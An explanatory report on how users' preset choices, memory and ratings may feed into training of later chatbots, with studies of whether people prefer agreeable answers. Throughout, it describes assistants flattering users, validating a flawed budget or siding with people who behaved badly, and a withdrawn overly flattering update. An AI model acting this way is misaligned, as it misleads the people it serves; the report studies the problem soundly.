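# Feedback Loops Between Users' Personalization Choices and the Training of Later AI Models

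## How could a user's choice of personality change the next model?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT users can pick a personality preset, a ready-made tone with a name like "Friendly" or "Cynical". They can also write standing instructions or let the program store details about them between conversations. Personalization means these and any other ways of adapting an assistant to one user.

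Users also react to what they get. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers shown side by side, and return the next day or stop using the assistant. Each reaction is a preference signal that a company can use to build its next model. People then react to that model, and their reactions can shape the one after it. This is a data feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs, or reactions to them, become training data for later models. Such a loop may make assistants flatter people more, and may make models' answers and users' opinions more alike. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small effect would reach many people.

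### How an assistant is built

A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the next piece of text well. This base model can continue almost any document, but it does not yet behave reliably like an assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training that follow pretraining for ChatGPT's models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example answers, some written by people and others by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules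 of behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. No program can check which of two tones is kinder, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, presents preferences as what developers reach for when no right answer exists. People compare two answers and mark the one they prefer. A pile of such judgments is preference data, and a reward model is a second model that learns from the pile to score new answers. The usual formula ties scores to choices:

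P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r_A - r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead for A raises its chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

A mild majority preference can become nearly uniform behavior in a single round of training. If people pick the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the reward model will score the warmer answer about 0.4 points higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise its average score, not to match the 60% split, and the warmer answer always scores higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the size of that penalty limits how far the model moves. With a penalty weight of 0.1 (an invented figure), the best attainable policy multiplies the odds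 of a warm answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 57. A model that started out warm half the time would end up warm about 98% of the time. Real training includes other scores that may favor less warmth, so this example is not a forecast.

### What a preset changes

Selecting a preset sets off none of this. The weights stay as they are, and only the text in front of the model changes.

That text is a list of messages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts them by source: the company, the application's developer, the user, the assistant's own earlier replies, and tools such as a web browser. A preset works through one of the company's messages, which users may not know are there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) prints part of the message behind "Nerdy", a preset the company has since retired. The message tells the model that it is "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".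 Written instructions and memory work the same way. The instructions, as OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains, tell ChatGPT what it should know about a user and how that user wants it to respond, while memory carries saved details into later conversations. There are also separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes as an addition to the preset.

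These layers can conflict. On its help page for personalities, OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious replies may tone down a playful preset. It also states that a preset doesn't change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules. The added text affects replies only while it is present, and users with other settings don't see its effect.

A user's choice of personality changes the next model only if someone incorporates it into training. However, a company may train its shared model to perform a preset well, as OpenAI did for "Nerdy" with a reward designed to encourage that style. In that case, the preset changes the model's weights before any user has rated anything.

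### The suspected loop

The loop has four links, and the numbers will serve for the rest of the report.

1. Users choose or reward agreeable answers.
2. The company records the choice and uses it.
3. The trained behavior reaches the model that everyone shares.
4. The new model changes what users see, believe and choose next.

Each of the four links is a factual claim that could be false even if the other three are true. People may like a friendly tone but still give lower ratings to an assistant that agrees with their mistakes. A company may record ratings and never train on them. Training might make the model warmer only for users who asked for warmth. Users might see more flattery without changing what they believe or choose.

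Even a complete loop will not necessarily escalate. Users who find the model too flattering can press thumbs-down, and a company can intervene, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering update within days. OpenAI then promised users a choice of several default personalities, saying that a single default cannot capture every preference. Such presets may give a company less reason to make the model warmer for everyone, since people who want warmth can select it. Whether presets have this effect or become a new source of signals depends mostly on link 2.

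The loop can arise even when a company doesn't want its models to flatter users, as long as flattery happens to score well on the signal used to train them. OpenAI's stated policy, for example, is against flattery. The company revised its rules in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that counts optimizing "for immediate approval" as a failure.

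### One thumbs-up, three routes

Link 2 covers three different mechanisms. Imagine that Ruth, a baker who wants to open a second shop, has selected the Friendly preset. She pastes in her budget, which assumes that the new shop will be full from its first week, and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant calls the plan brilliant and sets the figures out in a neat table, but doesn't mention the assumption about the first week. Ruth gives the reply a thumbs-up.

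On the reward route, a developer can train a model on millions of ratings like Ruth's thumbs-up to estimate how likely a user is to approve of an answer, then use that estimate as a score in reinforcement learning. The next model doesn't need to be trained on Ruth's budget. It writes new answers to other prompts, and those that resemble what people like Ruth approved of score higher. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI included a reward of this general kind, built from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

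If the developer keeps the preset's message attached to the training example, the model can learn to be warm when that message is present; otherwise, it learns to be warm regardless of the preset. Keeping the message attached may not be enough, though. OpenAI applied its "Nerdy" reward only to answers written under that preset, but a verbal habit the model picked up there became more common in other answers too.

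On the text route, the reply becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. The next model learns to reproduce the whole reply, with its praise, table and omission, including features Ruth never noticed. Selecting which outputs to keep for training is called curation. OpenAI found many examples of the "Nerdy" habit in a later model's fine-tuning data, and it describes how outputs written during reinforcement learning end up there. The company itself designed the reward behind the habit, so the case shows that models learn from earlier models' rewarded text, but not that users' ratings select that text. Ruth's own words may also be used in training. At the feature's launch, OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* said that the company takes steps to remove personal identifiers from users' instructions before using them to improve its models.

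In the release route, Ruth's rating helps the company choose which model to ship, and no model is trained on it. Suppose the company has two finished candidates for its next model and gives each to a small group of users, including Ruth. OpenAI compares such candidates by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use them. If enough users like Ruth prefer the candidate that is more effusive under the Friendly preset, the company may ship it to everyone, including people who never used the preset. This could happen even if her conversations were kept out of the training data, because the company needs only a tally of votes. OpenAI has acknowledged that favorable user reactions in such a test weighed in its decision to launch the April 2025 update.

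The routes also differ in how much they can change at once. In a release decision, developers can only choose among models that already exist. Reinforcement learning can move a model toward answers that no earlier model would have written, if those answers score higher. Copied text falls between these two because it makes existing answers more common.

### Flattery is not the same as kindness

Whether Ruth's answer was sycophantic depends on the definition. Under an early and still popular one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, a model is sycophantic when it gives responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That covers a false answer to a factual question, but it is hard to apply to a business plan, where nobody can look up the truth. In this report, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the situation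 calls for correction or doubt.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for sycophancy with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope. The answer shifts toward that cue. The shift makes the answer less honest or less careful, for example by dropping a needed correction or leaving a shaky premise unexamined. The reply to Ruth meets all three conditions, because her budget reflects her hope of a full shop, and the reply builds on that hope without giving the obvious warning. The test has been tried on only 48 items so far, so it is still fairly unclear how consistently people can apply it.

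The test rightly allows many warm or agreeable replies. "What an exciting step, but the first-week figure looks too hopeful" is warm and still corrects her. If her budget were sound, telling her so would be warranted agreement. Because it isn't, a curt "Yes, the plan works" would be sycophantic even without warmth. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly argues that politeness and cooperation can look like sycophancy and still do the user good.

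The sample answers on OpenAI's help page differ much more in tone than in substance across personalities. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly answer is "Probably", with reassurance that this is no moral failing. The Candid answer is also "Probably", with advice against filling the gap with a self-punishing story. The Efficient answer is that an hour's silence is not unusual and supports no conclusion. OpenAI chose these examples, and real answers under a warm preset may not follow this pattern.

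Praise should also be recorded in its own column. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position or the person. Most of the excessive praise in that study was for things users had produced, and the reply to Ruth likewise called her plan brilliant. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic describes a test that covers both agreement and praise. The company checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, speak frankly and give praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

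Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise can vary separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) worked largely with simple sums and facts that the model had been shown to get right. Agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who says 6 counts as genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" counts as praise whether or not the user is right. The researchers found a separate pattern of internal activity for each behavior, and they could change one behavior by strengthening or weakening its pattern while barely affecting the other two.

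This suggests that an assistant can be kind and still correct people. But a thumbs-up covers the whole answer, so we can't tell from Ruth's whether she liked the tone, the praise, the table or the missing warning. Training on it can make the model more likely to repeat all four, even if they are separable inside the model.

### Why sameness needs its own evidence

Homogenization is a loss of variety in models' output or in what their users think and write. Model collapse is a more specific failure in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose rare content first and quality later. A view that appears once in a thousand texts can easily be missing from the next batch, and a model trained only on that batch cannot recover it.

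Flattery doesn't necessarily make users' wording or opinions more alike. If one neighbor supports rent control and another opposes it, an assistant that tells each of them they are right is sycophantic, and it probably drives them further apart if it affects their opinions at all. An assistant that gives both the same careful summary isn't flattering either of them, but across millions of users it could narrow the range of arguments people encounter. Flattery and homogenization can also occur together, for instance when one shared model praises everybody's plans in the same few phrases. Even then, the wording may converge while opinions stay as varied as before.

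A researcher can detect sycophancy by asking the same question while changing the user's stated belief, then checking whether the answer follows the belief. No such test on one person can detect homogenization, because variety is a property of a group. Researchers instead need to collect many answers, or study many people, and compare how much they vary before and after.

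## Which user choices do companies record and train on?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that their conversations and ratings may be used for training, so part of link 2 is publicly documented. Both companies also count some personalization settings as training material. Neither says in its help pages whether it treats the simplest choice, picking "Friendly" from a menu, as a reason to train friendlier models.

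### What users can adjust

ChatGPT users can keep the Default style or switch to Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. They can also adjust warmth, enthusiasm and the use of emojis, headings and lists. According to OpenAI, if someone with the Friendly preset asks for computer code or a draft email, the result should follow the request rather than the preset. So a preset shows mostly in conversation and advice, where people are also most likely to ask what the assistant thinks of their plans.

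Written instructions allow finer control, and ChatGPT accepts up to 1,500 characters of them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Memory requires less effort because ChatGPT can compile it without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct the resulting summary and sometimes mark a remembered source as relevant or not relevant.

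Claude has similar layers. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists instructions for the whole account, instructions for a single project, and "styles" that set tone and format, which users can base on their own writing. Claude's memory covers communication preferences and working style, and by default it excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It* says this memory became available to free and paid users in March 2026. Claude can also search a user's past chats, and this feature is on by default once an account has it.

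The newest form of personalization is an agent that acts for the user. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026 and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). According to the Japanese launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), more than 4,000 apps are available and dots learn continually from feedback.

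"Learning" may mean only that the agent keeps notes on one person, as memory does, rather than that OpenAI adjusts the weights of a model other people use. But an agent with access to someone's accounts could supply much more detailed evidence of their preferences than a thumbs-up, such as whether they sent an email it drafted unchanged or rewrote it first.

### When a conversation becomes training data

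Suppose that Ruth, the baker who gave a thumbs-up to praise for her flawed budget, has never opened her ChatGPT settings. A setting named "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, so OpenAI may train on her conversation about the second shop. She can turn the setting off and keep her chat history, or opt out through the company's privacy portal. OpenAI promises not to train on conversations she starts after she does either, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

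By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business, university or healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its programming interface. It also excludes temporary chats, but saving one turns it into a regular chat. For connected apps, the main control covers "eligible" conversation content, and OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* notes that some sources carry further restrictions. OpenAI may use content from sessions in a program for sensitive cybersecurity work to improve its models, even if the user has turned the main control off.

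Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists three cases in which the company uses consumers' chats: the user allows it, the user joins a program such as the tester program, or the company flags the conversation for safety review. In the last case, Anthropic may train models that help enforce its usage rules. Anthropic doesn't state on that page whether the training setting is on by default for new accounts. It doesn't use incognito chats for ordinary model improvement, whatever the setting.

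Rating a response can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If Ruth has turned training off and then presses thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the budget. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It detaches the record from the user's ID and may train on it. Anthropic describes this separately from its main training permission and mentions no exemption for people who have refused that permission, so a thumbs-up to Claude probably overrides an opt-out too, though the wording leaves some doubt.

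Ruth's opt-out keeps her unrated conversations out of training, but these carry the least information about what she approves of. The conversations she rates can still be used, along with her ratings. Of the three routes, the opt-out mainly restricts the text route and leaves the reward route open for anyone who gives a thumbs up or down. It may not affect the release route at all, because OpenAI describes the control as covering the use of content for training.

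Companies also differ in how long they keep the data. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for legal and security needs and for chats that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT made from it.

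Anthropic also deletes chats from its storage within 30 days of a user's request. But if the user has allowed training, it may keep de-identified copies in its training systems for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. It keeps feedback for five years too. If a user withdraws permission, Anthropic will not use their old or new chats in future training runs. Anthropic says this does not affect runs that have already started or existing models.

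No company could easily offer more than that, because a trained model does not store Ruth's thumbs-up as an item that someone could find and remove. Her rating, together with everyone else's, changed a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. If a later model learns from that model's answers, some of the effect of her rating carries over even though her conversation is gone.

### Does a preset enter the record?

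OpenAI says it uses information from users' written instructions to improve its models, for example to teach a model to adapt to instructions "without overdoing it". It also lists "remembered information", along with chats, as material it may use when the main control is on. Anthropic's description is the broadest. It says the conversation data it may train on includes "custom styles or conversation preferences", as do the records it keeps when someone gives a thumbs up or thumbs down.

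OpenAI's help pages for personalities and for the warmth and emoji controls explain only how these settings change replies and do not mention training. The "Nerdy" reward shows that OpenAI can take presets into account during training, but not whether it records or trains on a user's choice of preset.

A company could keep the selected preset attached to each conversation as context, which would help contain the effect. Or it could treat the selection as a vote and, for example, make the default warmer if a third of users picked Friendly. Anthropic's wording fits the first use but doesn't establish the second, which neither company's help pages describe.

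A preset can influence training even when nobody records it, because the replies in the transcript already have its tone. In a hypothetical example, users who choose a Friendly preset see mostly warm replies and approve of 90% of them. Everyone else sees mostly plain replies and approves of 80% of them, but would approve of only 60% of warm ones. If the developer drops the preset from the record, warm replies will have a 90% approval rate in the data, compared with 80% for plain ones. A reward model trained on this data could easily learn to score warm replies higher for everyone, including the users who would like them less.

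The most worrying case is arguably a company recording too few of a user's settings, because its reward model then lacks the information that explains why the user was pleased. From a privacy standpoint, recording fewer settings can look like restraint.

### The contractors who read the chats

A company can train on a user's conversation without training on the user's opinion of it. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. The purposes included making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human-like.

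Here a contractor rates the reply to the user's question. A contractor who reads Ruth's chat can give the reply a low rating for ignoring the assumption about the first week, even though Ruth liked it. Such ratings counteract the suspected loop, but whether they do so enough depends on how much weight OpenAI gives them when it combines them with scores based on users' approval.

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how these reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, though not the username. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A reviewer could use it to judge whether a reply suits that user, and the more the rating depends on this, the closer it comes to a guess at whether the user would give a thumbs-up. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove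 personal details, but acknowledges that some get through.

OpenAI's documents are consistent with this reporting. OpenAI lists improving its models among the reasons authorized staff may view content, unless the user has opted out. In a privacy brochure, OpenAI says it gets human feedback from AI trainers, employees, red teamers (people who probe a model for harmful behavior) and users whose settings permit it.

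Other companies use human readers too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that it does so, and Constantin adds that this applies to users who have switched the training setting on. Google tells users of its Gemini assistant that people review some saved chats. Contract workers for Meta told reporters that they review people's exchanges with the company's chatbots to improve its AI, and that users often share private details, including their real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Human review shows that conversations feed back into development at these companies, but not that users' approval does.

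### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is one of several lawful grounds for using personal data. Another is the company's own "legitimate interests", which allows it to use the data without asking first, as long as the user's interests don't outweigh the company's and the user can object. A setting that is on by default can fit these rules, which helps explain why users so often have to opt out instead of opting in.

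The duty to inform people is harder to avoid. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must tell people about the recipients of their data before passing it on, and that judges must assess this duty from the company's perspective. Constantin reads this to mean that OpenAI had to tell users about recipients when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Italy's regulator had earlier fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said it would appeal.

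These rules protect the individual whose data it is, but they hardly address what a model learns from the data. A company that informs everyone properly and honors every objection can still train on the approval of everyone who didn't object, and the objectors will use the resulting model too.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, companies state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and whether they trained on data from their other products. The answers are useful but too coarse to show whether link 2 holds, because a company that trains only on chat text would give the same "yes" as one that also trains on thumbs-up ratings and preset choices. A count of votes between two finished models might not belong in the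 summary.

The Cyberspace Administration of China has proposed regulating the collection step more directly. Its draft rules on humanlike AI services, published for comment in December 2025, would bar companies from training on users' interaction data without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Separate consent means agreeing specifically to this use. Under such a rule, Ruth's conversation would not be used for training by default, whereas ChatGPT's default allows it. The draft covers services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, so it would clearly apply to a companion app, but whether it would apply to a general assistant with a Friendly preset is debatable.

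### Who is left in the data

Opting out removes a person's data but may not change what the company learns. If one user in five opted out at random, the proportions of the remaining votes would be much the same, and so the next model would be nearly the same. Ruth can opt out to keep her budget out of the training data, but this will do little about flattery in later models unless the people who opt out have different tastes from those who stay.

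Users who opt out of training may well have different preferences from those who don't, since opting out requires knowing that the control exists and caring enough to find it. The default exclusions probably matter more, because they remove whole kinds of use. Excluding business workspaces means that personal accounts supply a larger share of the data. A bookkeeper may want every error found at work and some comfort at home, but by default OpenAI trains only on the conversations in the personal account. People may also use temporary chats for their most delicate questions, or delete those conversations afterward, so the training data may underrepresent them too.

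Rating is a much finer filter than opting out, since a user has to act each time. Suppose half of all users prefer the warmer of two answers 80% of the time, and the other half prefer it 30% of the time. Across everyone, the warmer answer wins 55% of comparisons. Now suppose the first half vote four times as often. The recorded share is then

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

On the usual formula for reward models, a 55% share corresponds to a lead of about 0.2 points for the warmer answer, and a 70% share to a lead of about 0.85. Nobody has changed their mind, and nobody has voted dishonestly. The enthusiasts just pressed the button more. (These figures are invented too.)

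The opposite bias is just as possible. If annoyed people are more likely than contented ones to press a button, the data would understate how much users like warmth. The companies' help pages do not report who rates answers or how often, so outsiders can't tell which bias is closer to the truth. The bias might also differ between thumbs ratings, which users have to seek out, and side-by-side comparisons, which the assistant shows them.

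When a user turns training off, the company stops training on their unrated conversations but can still train on the ones they rated. Its data on that user then covers only the moments when they felt strongly enough to leave a rating. People who left because they found the assistant too flattering are missing from later rounds of training, whatever their settings were.

Developers can correct for some of these gaps by giving more weight to ratings from underrepresented users, provided they know something about who rated and who didn't. Privacy protections make that harder. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects the user's privacy, but it may also hide that a small group of users gave a large share of the ratings.

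## Do people prefer agreeable answers?

On average, people prefer agreeable answers, but the preference is weaker and less consistent than the usual account of flattering chatbots suggests. In experiments, people whose chatbot takes their side rate it somewhat higher than people whose chatbot tells them they were wrong. In preference datasets, the more agreeable answer wins by a modest margin, often because the user was right. Link 1 looks strongest where users judge conversations about their own conduct.

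### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with people who have behaved badly. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but eleven models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Most of those models are now well out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current assistants.

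The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or took the community's view. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a modified version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Afterward, everyone answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated difference in points between people who got the affirming chatbot and those who got the disapproving one.

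| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more, as both a capable and an honest adviser. All of these differences are statistically significant, but the ones that bear on link 1 are not large. In the live chat, the affirming chatbot raised people's stated willingness to return by 13%, which implies average ratings of roughly 5.3 for it and 4.7 for the disapproving chatbot. So even after eight turns of disapproval, people were on average inclined to use the chatbot again.

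The effects on people's judgment were bigger, especially in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. A company that counted only the ratings would conclude the affirming replies were better.

How far this result applies to ordinary chatbots depends on what the affirming chatbot was compared with. A preprint with the same title, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted the year before, gives the instructions for the live chat. One version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite of all three. A good adviser would rarely do either. The results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not whether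 they prefer it to a tactful reply such as "I see why you were angry, but she has a point".

The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. This suggests that an assistant can get some of the credit for agreeing just by staying neutral. Another weakness of the live chat is that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and the "sycophantic" chatbot would have been correct to agree with them.

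The experiments' measures also differed slightly from the signals that companies collect. Each participant rated only one chatbot, so nobody chose between the two. Participants stated their willingness to return minutes after the conversation, but the researchers did not test whether they would.

The participants' descriptions are probably more informative than their ratings. They called the affirming chatbot "objective" and "fair", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving one. So they probably weren't knowingly choosing flattery. They thought they had received a good assessment that happened to favor them. If Ruth, the baker with the flawed budget, presses thumbs-up for the same reason, her rating will look the same as one for a sound analysis.

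### The ordinary chatbot

Hall and Hart (2026) included the condition that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In *Computers in Human Behavior*, they ask whether AI makes people think less carefully, or whether people's own wish to be validated has made AI that way. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in the Korean essay *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"). Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

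People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who got the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign that they were thinking harder. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects on enjoyment and engagement as the validating one.

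That last result fits the suspected loop well, since you would expect it if training on people's preferences had already moved the default toward validation, but the evidence is indirect. The ordinary chatbot may have corrected people more often than the validating one and still been as pleasant to talk to. Lee reports the direction of each difference but not its size, so it is hard to say how close the two chatbots were. He also points out that the experiment covered one topic and one conversation per person, and that feeling you have learned something is different from making a better decision.

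Conversations like these are common. In a South Korean government survey cited by Lee, 44.1% of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month had used it for mental health or psychological counseling.

After the same conversations, the same kinds of people will favor the validating chatbot if asked whether they enjoyed the conversation, and the challenging one if asked whether they learned anything. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify enjoyment or learning, so each user decides what a thumbs-up means.

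### The claim that human feedback rewards agreement

The idea that people's ratings teach models to agree goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023). They examined HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful of two answers. They had a language model label the answers in about 15,000 pairs for features such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held fixed. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose.

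They also tested persuasively written answers that endorsed a user's misconception. Lee reports that both people and reward models chose these over correct answers often enough to matter, though not usually.

This work made it plausible that sycophancy starts with human preferences. However, most things people tell a chatbot are probably true, and a crowdworker who prefers the answer that accepts a true statement is judging correctly. To find out how much of the preference is for flattery, researchers have to check whether the user was right.

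### Checking the user's claim first

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a language model at Meta that grades answers for inappropriate agreement. Their paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also covers automated judges and user profiles. The grader first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer on a scale from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, explicit validation. If the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, the grader flags inappropriate agreement.

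The claim in Ruth's budget that the new shop will be full from its first week would probably count as unsupported. A reply that calls the plan brilliant and bases a table on that claim would score at or near 6, and the grader would flag it. If she had shown a waiting list long enough to fill the shop, the same reply could get the same score without a flag. The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 275 of 299 test items, and it did about as well on 99 more items labeled by five experts.

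The researchers ran the grader on three datasets: HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two models' answers on an open website and vote; and Community Alignment, where people in five countries chose among four answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, leaving 41,783 graded instances.

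For each pair, they asked whether the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other. In HH-RLHF, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The table shows this gap for all three collections, first overall and then for particular kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
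|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

In all three collections, people favored agreement with valid factual claims. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored the more agreeable answer, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers barely favored it, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. If people simply liked being agreed with, all three groups would have favored the more agreeable answer even when the user was wrong.

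The gap also overstates how much people like flattery, because it counts any step along the scale. Someone who prefers a gentle correction to a blunt one has chosen the "more agreeable" answer, even though both answers correct the user. The flag for inappropriate agreement avoids this problem, and its gaps are much smaller, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

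The grader also flags the reverse mistake, contradicting a user who is right. In every collection, preferred answers contained this mistake less often than rejected ones. In Chatbot Arena the difference was 4.1 points, twice the gap for inappropriate agreement. So part of what looks like a preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected. A developer who carelessly trains a model to agree less could easily end up with one that annoys users who are right.

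The individual rows may be unreliable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models, the overall gaps stayed positive in all three collections, but any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Some rows may also rest on few comparisons, because the researchers report any row with more than 100. With 200 comparisons, half of them ties, chance would typically move the gap by about 5 points. Community Alignment's true gap could therefore be zero, but Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

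### A weak preference can still matter

Ties make the overall gaps look smaller than they are. If we set them aside, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The live chat run by Cheng and colleagues points to a similar figure. Judging from the spread of the ratings, a random person who had the affirming chatbot would give it a higher rating than a random person gave the disapproving one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. (This is a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped ratings, and comparing different people's ratings isn't the same as asking one person to choose.)

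A 59% preference is almost the same as the invented 60% preference for warm answers in the earlier example, which reinforcement learning turned into warm answers 98% of the time, so a weak preference can still be harmful. The audit does weaken the idea that the data contain a clear instruction to flatter. A reward model that could distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would learn from HH-RLHF mostly to agree with people who are right. One that couldn't might learn that agreement is rewarded in general, because agreement usually goes with being right in its training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they examined the labels without training a model on them.

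The audit also does not show that agreeableness caused an answer to win. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model's answers may also be better written or more knowledgeable. Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effects of such features with a regression, which the audit did not do.

### Who chooses, and in what role

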